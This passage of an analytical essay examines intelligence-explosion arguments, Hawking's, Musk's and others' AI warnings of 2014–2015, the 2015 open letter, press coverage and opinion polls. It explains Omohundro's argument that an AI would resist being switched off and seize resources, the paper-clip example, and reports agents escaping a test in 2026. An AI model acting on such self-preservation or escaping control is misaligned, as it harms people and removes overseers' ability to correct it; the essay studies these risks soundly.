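| 1.39 (the average values) | 1.5 years |
| 1.9 | 10 months |

At the bottom of the range, takeoff would be slow by Bostrom's definition. Around 1, the exact value matters less than the debate about it suggests, because progress at today's pace would still bring the thousandfold gain in under four years. None of the figures include any jump at the start, when millions of AI researchers would replace thousands of people.

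The central estimates may also be too high. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume a value of at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The most likely explanation is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so gains attributed to researchers came partly from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers have a lot of computing power and small gains when they don't.

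Accounting for other omitted factors could raise *r*. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better use of tools. They also count only the number of researchers, although one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which draws on an earlier study of software research, similarly concludes that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth but that the evidence is inconclusive.

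### Computing power for experiments

The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* describes this constraint with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If σ is below 1, no amount of labour can raise effective research effort above a fixed ceiling. For example, if σ is 0.5 and labour and computing power count equally, an unlimited number of researchers using today's computers would produce only twice today's effective effort.

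An explosion through software alone probably requires σ to be at least 1. It could still happen with σ below 1 if every advance made further advances so much easier that a constant research effort was enough. But then a fixed number of human researchers could cause the explosion too, and nothing in the history of AI suggests that they can.

According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out an explosion through software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so the results of small experiments can be misleading. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. More efficient software doesn't remove the constraint by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed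 for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

### The time each cycle takes

Bostrom's equation also assumes that improvements take effect continuously. In practice, a company has to train a new model before it can use it, and Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. Ord shows that, with such delays, intelligence can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of each cycle shrinks towards zero fast enough. If cycles have any minimum length, intelligence may grow faster than exponentially, but it always stays finite.

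The example with falling recalcitrance shows the effect. Suppose improvements arrive in batches at intervals of 0.1, and the system's intelligence at the start of each interval determines the size of the batch. At time 0.5, when the continuous formula gives infinity, intelligence is only about 7. It still grows explosively, passing a million by time 1.

Ord thinks the improvement cycles very likely have a minimum length. A developer can change the software around a model in seconds, but a better training method takes months and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly begin at the pace of human research and speed up as automation shortened the cycles. Once the cycles could get no shorter, it could settle into much faster exponential growth and finally level off. The ceiling might be well below the ultimate limits of intelligence, for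 example at the best that neural networks can do on silicon chips. People would still be left behind if it were far above the human level.

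## Hawking's public warnings of 2014 and 2015

Bostrom argued for a fast takeoff in a book, but Hawking usually had only a few sentences. Between April 2014 and October 2015 he put the argument to the public, using different premises each time, in an article written with three other scientists, two interviews in the same week, and written answers to Reddit users.

| Claim | Article, spring 2014 | Interviews, December 2014 | Reddit answers, October 2015 |
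|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will design AI better than people do | Calls it possible | Assumes it | Makes it the threshold |
| Each improvement will come as soon or sooner | Calls it possible | Asserts it | Calls it possible |
| The gains will extend across domains | Gives imagined examples | Assumes it | Assumes it |
| Humans cannot keep pace | Leaves it out | Asserts it | Leaves it out |
| The machines would harm people | Depends on whether anyone can control them | Calls it possible, without a reason | Depends on the machines' goals |

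### The article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

Hawking wrote the article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Huffington Post ran it in April 2014 and The Independent on 1 May. The article opened with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind lives on inside a computer. The four began there because the film might tempt people to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and they thought doing so could be the worst mistake in history.

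The dangers in Hawking's warnings differed in how soon they might arrive. In the near term, armies might use weapons that choose and attack their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring great wealth and great economic upheaval. Later, machines might surpass human intelligence and keep improving their own design. The short-term effects would depend on who controls AI, while the long-term effects would depend on whether anyone can control it. Only the long-term danger needs the four premises, because the earlier ones don't require AI that redesigns itself.

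Much of this material was older than the article. In Edge's *Life As We Know It*, Tegmark had already cited Good and Vinge and imagined machines outsmarting financial markets and manipulating leaders. In *The Future of AI*, his slides for a 2013 conference, Russell had called success in AI the biggest event in human history. Hawking's name brought the case a far larger audience, but his support was not an independent second opinion. The four were also a little more cautious than Tegmark had been alone. He had written that if superhuman AI happened, its effects "will be explosive", whereas the joint article called an explosive transition "possible".

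Their main argument for that possibility came from physics. They wrote that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", because no physical law prevents particles from forming a better computer than the human brain. That reason supports a weaker claim. Physics does limit computing (no signal can travel faster than light, for example), but nothing suggests that the brain is anywhere near those limits. This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level, which removes one possible obstacle to premise 1. It doesn't show that engineers can find a better arrangement of particles, or how long the search would take.

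The four relied on Good for the rest of their argument. They wrote that superhuman machines "could repeatedly improve their design" but did not ask whether the improvements would get smaller. They supported premise 3 by inviting readers to imagine AI that beats the markets, out-invents researchers, out-manipulates leaders and develops weapons people can't understand. Success is easy to test in trading but not in politics, and the same difficulty weakens Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for this premise.

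### The alien message

The article's best-remembered passage compares the arrival of advanced AI to that of aliens. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet the four thought this was more or less how the world was treating AI. Russell told the story at greater length in slides posted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded. In his version, the aliens email the United Nations and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

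The comparison illustrates well that people can have good reason to prepare for an arrival even if they know neither its exact date nor the visitors' intentions. It misleads in one respect, because the aliens are already on their way whatever anyone does, whereas people decide whether to build AI and what kind. This makes the situation less hopeless than the story suggests and gives preparation a better chance of working.

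In his essay for Edge, Tegmark proposed that if there were even a 1% chance of a singularity within a lifetime, humanity should spend at least 1% of GDP on studying the issue. Worldwide, that would have been more than $700 billion a year. The two percentages need not match, because the right amount depends on how much the spending would reduce the danger. The joint article asked for less. It said that hardly anyone did serious research on the subject outside four non-profit institutes, and urged readers to ask what they could do to improve the odds.

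Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 to work on making AI beneficial. In 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments, he was still using the alien story, telling Time that humanity had "returned to the office".

The article doesn't discuss biological evolution or whether people could improve themselves as well, so it doesn't explain why humans couldn't keep up. Tegmark had considered human self-improvement in his essay, where he discussed brain implants and an eventual merger with superintelligent computers. He warned that such a merger might feel more like a hostile corporate takeover.

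### What Hawking told the BBC

Hawking answered a question about AI on 2 December 2014, when he was in London to show the press a new communication system. Intel had built it with the British company SwiftKey, and it let him speak and write twice as fast as before. The BBC's Rory Cellan-Jones asked about AI because SwiftKey's part of the system used machine learning. According to Bishop's *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Cellan-Jones asked how far engineers had come towards creating it.

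Hawking hardly touched on that. Ingham and Mollard (2014) quoted more of his reply than most in *Artificial intelligence*, a report for the news agency AFP. He first said that existing, primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, but he thought the development of full AI could spell the end of the human race. Once humans develop AI, he said, "it would take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. The sentence about slow biological evolution followed.

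The best-known short quotation leaves out "But I think" and the praise that came before it. It often also leaves out "Once humans develop artificial intelligence", which turns a conditional statement into a plain forecast. The change is small, though, because "once" already treats the arrival of such an AI as a matter of time.

Hawking said that AI *could* end the human race, but that it *would* take off and that humans *would* be superseded. He was more certain that machines would overtake people than that they would destroy them. Quoting only the sentence about the end of the human race therefore presents his less certain claim without his reasoning.

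That reasoning states two of the four premises, that improvement would speed up and that humans are too slow to compete. It implies the other two. An AI that takes off "on its own" must already be at least as good as its makers at designing AI, and it can supersede humans only if its gains extend well beyond AI design. Hawking again gave no reason for the ever increasing rate, and he did not explain why being superseded might mean the end of the human race.

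### The fuller version in the Financial Times

The Financial Times interview seems to state the same argument more fully, because it includes figures. Hawking repeated, almost word for word, his 2001 comparison between 18 years for genetic engineering and 18 months for computers. He also reused a phrase from June 2014, when he told the comedian John Oliver in HBO's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview* that AI could "outsmart us all".

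Moore's law describes how fast human engineers improved computers, so the figures don't support Hawking's claim to the BBC that AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. In 2014 nobody had data on how fast machines would improve their own design.

In the 2001 wording that Angelica published, Hawking followed his warning about computers with a call for direct connections to the brain. In the 2014 version, the sentence about slow biological evolution follows the same warning instead. Either Hawking had given up on the remedy or the newspaper left it out, so readers saw premise 4 without the objection that Hawking, its best-known advocate, had once raised against it.

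The only remedy Hawking proposed in the interview was to settle other planets. He thought a disaster on Earth was nearly certain within the next 1,000 or 10,000 years, and wanted self-sustaining colonies so that the human race would survive it. Colonies might well save people from a nuclear war or an engineered virus, but they would be much less useful against hostile superintelligent machines, which could travel through space more easily than people can, as Hawking had pointed out in his 1996 lecture.

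### Carpenter, Shanahan and other replies

The same BBC report included a less gloomy reply from Rollo Carpenter, whose chatbot, Cleverbot, learned from its past conversations and had persuaded many people that they were talking to a human. Carpenter said the world was a long way from having the computing power or the algorithms for full AI, but he expected it within the next few decades. He believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that it would help solve many of the world's problems.

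He disagreed with Hawking less than this suggests. He disputed none of the four premises, and "a decently long time" does not mean for ever. He also accepted that full AI might conceivably destroy people, so his optimism was, in the BBC's word, a bet, and he had as much reason as Hawking to want research into preventing that outcome.

Ben Medlock, co-founder of SwiftKey, doubted that full AI was near. In the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, he welcomed Hawking's intervention but recalled that the field's founders, including Turing, had been far too optimistic. He thought people greatly underestimated the complexity of the human mind, and that replicating the brain's processes was a very distant prospect. That complexity is a good reason to doubt early dates for full AI if AI has to copy the brain, but a weaker one if it can reach similar abilities another way.

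Experts who spoke to Ingham and Mollard were divided. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, did not expect full AI in his lifetime, because machines lacked the common-sense knowledge that people use to cope with messy surroundings. Language models have since absorbed much of this knowledge from text. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, said Hawking had no data to support his central claim that a technology would develop separately from humans. Ganascia was right about the data, but the lack of evidence counted equally against anyone who was sure that it could not happen.

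Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, responded to Hawking on the BBC's evening news. In a notice for Imperial, Royston Ingram described Shanahan as one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook. Ingram gave no argument for this outlook and directed readers to a video in which Shanahan briefly introduced AI.

Shanahan set out his own position in a Cambridge lecture eleven weeks later, and part of it was close to Hawking's. According to the abstract of *Minds Like Ours* (Shanahan, 2015), an AI engineered from first principles would reach its goals in ways that are hard to predict and therefore hard to control, especially if it could improve its own design. But he didn't think AI had to take this form. He suggested that engineers could instead try to make AI human-like as well as human-level, most obviously by basing its architecture on the human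 brain.

People could more easily guess the goals of an AI that closely resembled them. It might also improve more slowly because, as Chalmers argued about brain emulation, a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But people with great power are not always safe, and such an AI might share human ambition and rivalries. This approach could also help only if developers chose it, and most chose another. Shanahan was still unafraid. *Outreach*, a list of his public appearances, records that he spoke against the motion "This House Fears the Rise of Artificial Intelligence" at the Cambridge Union in October 2016.

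### A threshold, snails and no date

Hawking gave his most careful account in October 2015, when he answered questions from Reddit's science forum. The moderators had begun collecting questions on 27 July, and he chose the ones he felt able to answer, according to his *Science AMA Series* (2015). Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015) reprinted the questions about AI. Several came from people who taught or studied the subject, and they pressed him on the points that the interviews had skipped.

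One user asked how intelligent AI could become before people should say "enough". Hawking set the threshold at the point where an AI becomes better than humans at AI design, so that it can improve itself recursively without human help. He had earlier told the BBC that the danger lay in "full" AI. This threshold is narrower and matches premise 1. It is also easier to watch for, because researchers can compare an AI's designs with their own.

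Beyond that line, Hawking wrote, "we may face an intelligence explosion". In December he had used "would", and "may" fits the evidence better. But he now described a more dramatic possible result, in which machines ultimately exceed people in intelligence by more than people exceed snails. That gap is even wider than the one Chalmers required of superintelligence, which was the gap between a mouse and a genius. Hawking gave no argument for a gap of that size.

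The same user asked whether a creature could be more intelligent than its creator. Hawking answered that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. Einstein is a poor example, because his parents didn't design him. The ape example is better, because natural selection produced human intelligence without having any itself. A chess program that beats its programmers would have been a better example than either, although it surpasses them at only one skill.

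Hawking wrote that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and advised readers not to trust anyone who was sure that it would, or would not, arrive in their lifetime. *Worries Hawking* reports that earlier that year, at a conference in London, he said computers would overtake humans within 100 years. The two statements are compatible, because few readers would live that long, but the forecast was too confident given the lack of consensus.

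Hawking argued that learning how to make AI beneficial might take decades, so researchers should begin now "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on". This argument didn't depend on the forecast. Suppose the safety research takes thirty years. Researchers could wait twenty years if human-level AI were fifty years away, but they would already be ten years late if it were twenty years away. Since nobody knew either number, Medlock and Cohn's observation that full AI was far off was not enough to show that the work could wait.

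### From superseded to harmed

"Superseded" suggests one species driving out another, and Bishop took it to mean that humanity would lose its place on the evolutionary ladder. A biologist on Reddit objected that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favoured those that reproduce most. An AI would have no such history, so the biologist asked why it would want to take over anything.

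Hawking accepted the point. An AI that people have designed can in principle have any goals, he wrote, and it is a mistake to assume that it will have those of an evolved creature. He then gave a different reason for concern, which he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. An extremely intelligent AI has some goal, which may be quite harmless.
2. It is more likely to achieve the goal if it continues to exist and has more resources.
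3. It will therefore probably try to survive and to acquire resources, whatever the goal is.
4. People already use some of those resources, and may lose them.

Bostrom's well-known example is an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible. In Undark's retelling, *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017), the machine might turn everything into paper clips, including people, and removing people would also stop them from switching it off. Bostrom also lists cognitive improvement among an AI's likely goals. This matters for the earlier part of Hawking's argument because it gives a machine a motive to make itself more intelligent.

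The argument is also a reply to two objections from the months before. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, had told Ingham and Mollard that the will to survive is hard-wired into people and very difficult to build into a machine. On Omohundro's account nobody has to build it in, because a machine that can plan will predict that it can't finish its task if it is switched off. Bishop asked why a robot would set out to subjugate mankind unless an engineer had programmed it to. An engineer might cause this just by programming an ordinary goal carelessly.

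In 2014, John Oliver asked Hawking why he couldn't simply unplug a dangerous robot. Hawking replied with a joke about a computer that is asked whether there is a God. "There is now," it answers, and lightning strikes the plug so that nobody can turn it off. A machine with a reason to stay switched on, and enough ability, would take precautions before anyone reached the plug. It wouldn't need to fear death to do this. Tegmark noted in his Edge essay that an AI with a backup would lose only its most recent memories. Such a machine could be indifferent to losing any one copy, as long as another remained to do the work.

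A teacher of AI asked Hawking how to handle what he called "the Terminator Conversation" with his students. Hawking replied that the real risk with AI was competence, not malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, he said, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". Tegmark used the same example that month in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, and added that the engineer was more powerful than the ants.

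In interviews, Hawking had warned of people being superseded by AI, which explained why they would be unable to resist it. His Reddit answers added the conflict over goals and resources. The serious danger comes from the combination of the two. People can probably stop an AI whose goals conflict with theirs if it is no more capable than they are, and they have little to fear from a far more capable AI that shares their goals.

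The conflict is still not certain, and Hawking himself said "probably". Omohundro's reasoning is strongest for goals without a natural end, such as making as many paper clips as possible. An AI that has to answer one question by noon on a single computer gains little from acquiring a power station. Designers might also give a machine other goals that outweigh survival, such as obeying an order to stop, though they would have to be sure it had really adopted them.

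People could also lose resources without going extinct. The reservoir in Hawking's analogy floods one anthill but doesn't harm ants elsewhere. The paper-clip machine would threaten people everywhere because its goal has no limit, but Hawking didn't argue that real machines would have unlimited goals.

He also described how machines could harm people by replacing them as workers, even without an intelligence explosion and even if the machines did exactly what their owners wanted. Asked about unemployment, he wrote that if machines produce everything people need, the outcome will depend on how the wealth is distributed. Everyone could live in luxurious leisure, or most people could end up miserably poor if the machines' owners successfully lobbied against sharing the wealth. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

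## Musk, Gates, the 2015 open letter and the press

Between June 2014 and March 2015, Tesla and SpaceX chief Elon Musk, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak gave warnings that reporters often grouped with Hawking's. All three thought machines might become dangerous once they surpassed people. Only Musk mentioned self-improvement, and he did so in remarks that were not the ones that became famous.

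### Musk's remarks of 2014

On 17 June 2014 Musk told CNBC why he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, quotes him as saying that he wasn't after a return and liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on". Musk himself brought up the film *The Terminator*. He said the people in the film who built the AI "didn't expect" what followed, and he compared this to Monty Python's line that nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition (TheBlaze, 2014). He also said that there were some scary outcomes and that people should try to make sure the outcomes were good (Fortune, 2017).

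This argument from unforeseen consequences is a fair reason for care, but it would apply just as well to a new pesticide, and it doesn't involve machines that design better machines.

On 3 August Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces this post and a second one, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. The image is close in meaning to "superseded", the word Hawking used four months later. Musk gave no reasons in either post, but *Superintelligence* argues at length from self-improvement. According to The Christian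 Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, he also suggested Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which makes the same argument.

Musk came closest to making the argument himself at a Vanity Fair conference in early October. The bioethics news site Genethique quotes him as saying that nobody realised how far and how quickly AI had advanced, which is a claim about the speed of human engineers. But he then said that the effect would be very bad if a machine was improving itself recursively and had a goal detrimental to humanity. Hawking later gave the same warning without the premise about goals. Musk didn't explain why the improvements would keep coming.

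Musk made his best-known remark on 24 October, while answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose advisory board he had joined, printed the answer at length. He said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". He then said that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and described the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, which he said "doesn't work out".

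Musk's demon story is about overconfidence. It illustrates the question in Hawking's joint article of whether anyone can control AI in the long term. But a demon is powerful from the moment it appears, so the story leaves out the stage that the four premises describe, in which a machine that people can still control becomes one that they can't.

### Gates and Wozniak

Gates took questions on Reddit on 28 January 2015. One user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* gives his reply, which addressed only the first question. He said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do a lot of jobs at first without being superintelligent, which he thought should be positive if people managed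 it well. "A few decades after that", he said, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were not concerned.

Gates described the order in which events would happen but not what would cause them. His timeline of a few decades fits steady progress by human engineers at least as well as an intelligence explosion. It also suggests a slow takeoff, unless the early jobs he had in mind need much less than human-level AI. Not everyone at Microsoft agreed with him. Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft's research division, had said a few days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

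In March, Wozniak told the Australian Financial Review that "computers are going to take over from humans, no question" (Entis, 2015, *Steve Wozniak*). He had long dismissed such ideas, but recent advances had brought him round to Kurzweil's view. He reasoned that people would build devices to take care of everything, and that these devices would one day outpace human thought and "get rid of the slow humans" so that companies would run better (Trusted Reviews, *Apple's Steve Wozniak*).

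This argument from speed supports part of premise 4. A manager who needs a week for a decision can't compete with a machine that makes equally good decisions in a second. But Wozniak didn't say that the machines would design their successors, and Vinge's example of the dog shows that faster thinking isn't necessarily better. Wozniak also described people losing control of companies, a less severe outcome than extinction.

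Wozniak soon changed his mind. In March he had suggested that AI might surpass human intellect in thirty years. In June he told a technology conference in Austin, Texas, that it would be hundreds of years before machines could take charge, and that they would then treat people well, much as people treat dogs. "So I got over my fear," Fortune (2015) quotes him as saying. AI had not changed enough in three months to justify moving the date by centuries, so neither forecast deserves much weight.

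| Remark | Reason for concern | Argument from self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Musk on CNBC, June 2014 | Inventors may not foresee the results | None |
| Musk on Twitter, August 2014 | None, apart from Bostrom's book | Only by recommending the book |
| Musk at Vanity Fair's conference, October 2014 | Fast progress, and a self-improving machine with a harmful goal | Brief |
| Musk at MIT, October 2014 | People overrate their power to control AI | None |
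| Gates on Reddit, January 2015 | Machines will be strong enough within decades | None |
| Wozniak, March 2015 | Machines will think faster than people | None |

The agreement of so many famous people adds little to the evidence, though it impressed reporters. Gates and Wozniak spoke after the others had made headlines, Gates cited Musk, and Musk had been reading Bostrom.

### The open letter

In January 2015, about two weeks before Gates's answer, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that was much milder than any of these remarks. The signatories wanted more research on making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They thought the possible benefits were huge and might include an end to disease and poverty. They did not ask for a pause or new laws, and they did not mention extinction.

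Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote a longer document on research priorities to go with the letter. Its short-term topics include unemployment, the legal liability of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. For the technical work it sets out four problems:

- **Verification** is proving that a system meets its specification.
- **Validity** is making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't do unwanted things anyway.
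- **Security** is keeping out people who would manipulate the system.
- **Control** is being able to correct the system after it has begun to operate.

The same four areas appear again in the long-term part, which covers more capable systems. Verification becomes harder there because a system might modify itself many times, and a proof about the first version may not hold for the tenth.

The document treats an intelligence explosion as something to investigate. It cites a panel of AI researchers that Horvitz had helped to lead in 2008 and 2009. The panel's members were generally sceptical that an explosion would happen, but some wanted research to define the idea better and estimate how likely it was. Nobody had to accept premise 2 to sign, which helps to explain the range of signatories. Hawking and Musk signed, as did DeepMind's founders, Google's research director Peter Norvig, the deep-learning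 pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and Horvitz himself.

A few days later, Musk gave the institute $10 million for this kind of research. That July it awarded about $7 million, some of it from another donor, to 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to an AI policy centre led by Bostrom. Other teams studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, and how it could explain its decisions. These questions are useful even if machines never improve themselves at a growing rate.

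The BBC headlined its report on the letter "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the experts had asked for more research and had not promised to limit it.

### Headlines and the Terminator

Other outlets treated the individual remarks as the BBC had treated the letter. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in its headline and first paragraph, and only then quoted Musk's full sentence, which included "if I were to guess" and "probably". The Week announced that AI "is a threat to humans", whereas Gates had said that it would become a concern some decades after machines took over many jobs. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) put the most vivid phrase in its headline, where it was more likely to attract readers than Musk's call for oversight.

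International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* changed the meaning of Musk's warning as well as its tone. An existential threat is a threat to humanity's survival. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 was killing thousands of people and needed immediate attention, but it did not threaten humanity's survival. Someone could therefore agree with Musk about AI and still put Ebola first that autumn.

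The Terminator comparison caused a different kind of confusion. Musk had mentioned the films, in which a self-aware computer system called Skynet tries to wipe out humankind, to make a point about accidents. Weiss's headline, "I'm Afraid of a 'Terminator'-Like Catastrophe", was in the first person, as if Musk had said it. Consumerist's *Elon Musk Cites ‘Terminator’ As A Reason To “Keep An Eye On* (2014) opened with a joke about the chains that "our robot overlords" would put on people. A reader of either article would picture hostile robots, and might reasonably dismiss the whole subject, since nobody was building such robots. When the Future of Life Institute announced its grants, Tegmark said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it distracted from the real issues.

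Musk himself, not the press, chose the film and the demon as comparisons, and Hawking's joint article also began with a film. People who want attention for an abstract risk have good reason to use a familiar image, but they can't control which part of it an editor keeps.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured AI coverage in the New York Times, which gives a fuller picture than a few striking headlines. (Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher whom The Week contrasted with Gates.) They collected more than three million articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and picked out the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for relevance to AI and for optimism or pessimism, and marked which of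 a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

The share of articles that discussed AI rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. The number of such articles grew even faster, because AI articles had also become more common.

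The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, so a handful of articles could shift the figure for any single year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers marked it. They tested this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, by checking the paragraphs themselves, and found that about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two votes would have removed these errors but missed 41% of the true cases. An article can also describe a fear in order to dismiss it, so a mention is not necessarily an endorsement.

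To see whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015. When the program marked a comment as expressing fear of losing control, it was right about four times in five, and the trend on Reddit resembled the newspaper's. They took their results to suggest that more of the public believed dangerous AI might soon be possible. Reddit users are hardly typical of the public, so the comments are weak evidence for that conclusion.

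The New York Times was covering the fear of losing control of AI five years before Hawking spoke to the BBC in 2014. One of the study's examples is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The article describes a meeting of the same panel that the research-priorities document cites, so the researchers' own discussions had helped to bring the fear into the newspaper. Hawking and Musk appear in the study's 2015 examples, and may well have strengthened a trend that had already begun. Science fiction was not especially prominent in those years. Its link with AI in the newspaper's subject labels was strongest in the early 1990s.

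### What people told pollsters

YouGov asked Americans about Hawking's warning the month he gave it. *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* reports that 27% thought full AI would probably lead to the end of humanity and 50% thought it probably would not. Among people under 30, 38% thought it probably would, compared with 17% of those over 65.

Hawking had said only that AI *could* end the human race. Someone who put the chance at one in ten would agree with him but still have to answer "probably would not", so YouGov's results can't show how many people shared his view.

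A few months later Monmouth University asked a better question. Between 30 March and 2 April 2015, it telephoned 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that "machines with artificial intelligence" "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the ...". It used the same wording with 805 adults in January 2023 (Monmouth University, 2023). In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results.

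| Answer | Monmouth, 2015 | Monmouth, 2023 | Quinnipiac, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried or concerned | 16% | 25% | 38% |
| Somewhat | 28% | 30% | 35% |
| Not too worried, or not so concerned | 28% | 28% | 14% |
| Not at all | 27% | 16% | 11% |

The first two columns are comparable. The worried share rose 11 points, from 44% to 55%, which is more than the roughly 6.5 points that sampling error alone could easily produce. The third column doesn't continue the series because its wording is easier to agree with. A person may be "concerned" without being "worried", and it takes less to think that AI could "potentially threaten" survival than that it could "eventually pose a threat" to it. Some of the increase since 2023 is probably real, but nobody can say how much.

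Polls that word the question differently give much lower figures for 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between late May and early June, in which 27% called extinction likely. Yet only 6% of those voters put AI among their two most important issues. People who expected AI to kill everyone would presumably rank it higher, so many respondents may not hold these views firmly.

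Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, warns that small changes in wording can shift poll results substantially, and that online polls that anyone can join may be badly biased. He compared five surveys based on random samples and found that in all of them, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively.

### Why the polls can't show an effect

Polls cannot show whether Hawking, Musk and the others frightened the public, because nobody had asked the Monmouth question before they spoke. The closest baseline is a more general question from 1987, when 39% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 20% expected more good than harm. When Monmouth repeated it, the figures were 42% and 11% in 2015, and 41% and 9% in 2023. Much of the pessimism therefore predated Hawking's warning by a generation, and because 28 years passed between the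 first two polls, the warnings are only one of many possible reasons for the change.

The people who had heard the most about AI weren't the most worried. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 44% of those who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were very or somewhat worried, against 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. This is slight evidence against the idea that the warnings caused the worry, but education could have hidden an effect. College graduates had heard more about AI and were much less worried than other people, at 28%. The poll also asked what people had heard about AI, not whether they had heard the warnings.

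By Monmouth's second poll, in 2023, ChatGPT was another obvious influence. OpenAI had released it two months earlier, and 60% of Americans had heard of programs like it. Three times as many people had heard a lot about AI as in 2015. The September 2026 polls followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* adds that an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned that month over fears for humanity's survival.

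Opinion has also moved in ways that warnings from a decade earlier can't explain. In 2023 YouGov found 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. It has since risen, but unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Party politics is a more likely cause of this split than Hawking's warnings.

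Researchers could isolate the effect of Hawking's words by showing them to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone the same question. The difference between the two halves would measure the effect, at least for a day or two. Researchers would also need to ask what people were afraid of. When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Many of the 73% who feared for human survival may therefore have been thinking of people using AI to do harm, which doesn't require AI that can improve itself.

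## The replies of Brooks, Walsh and other critics

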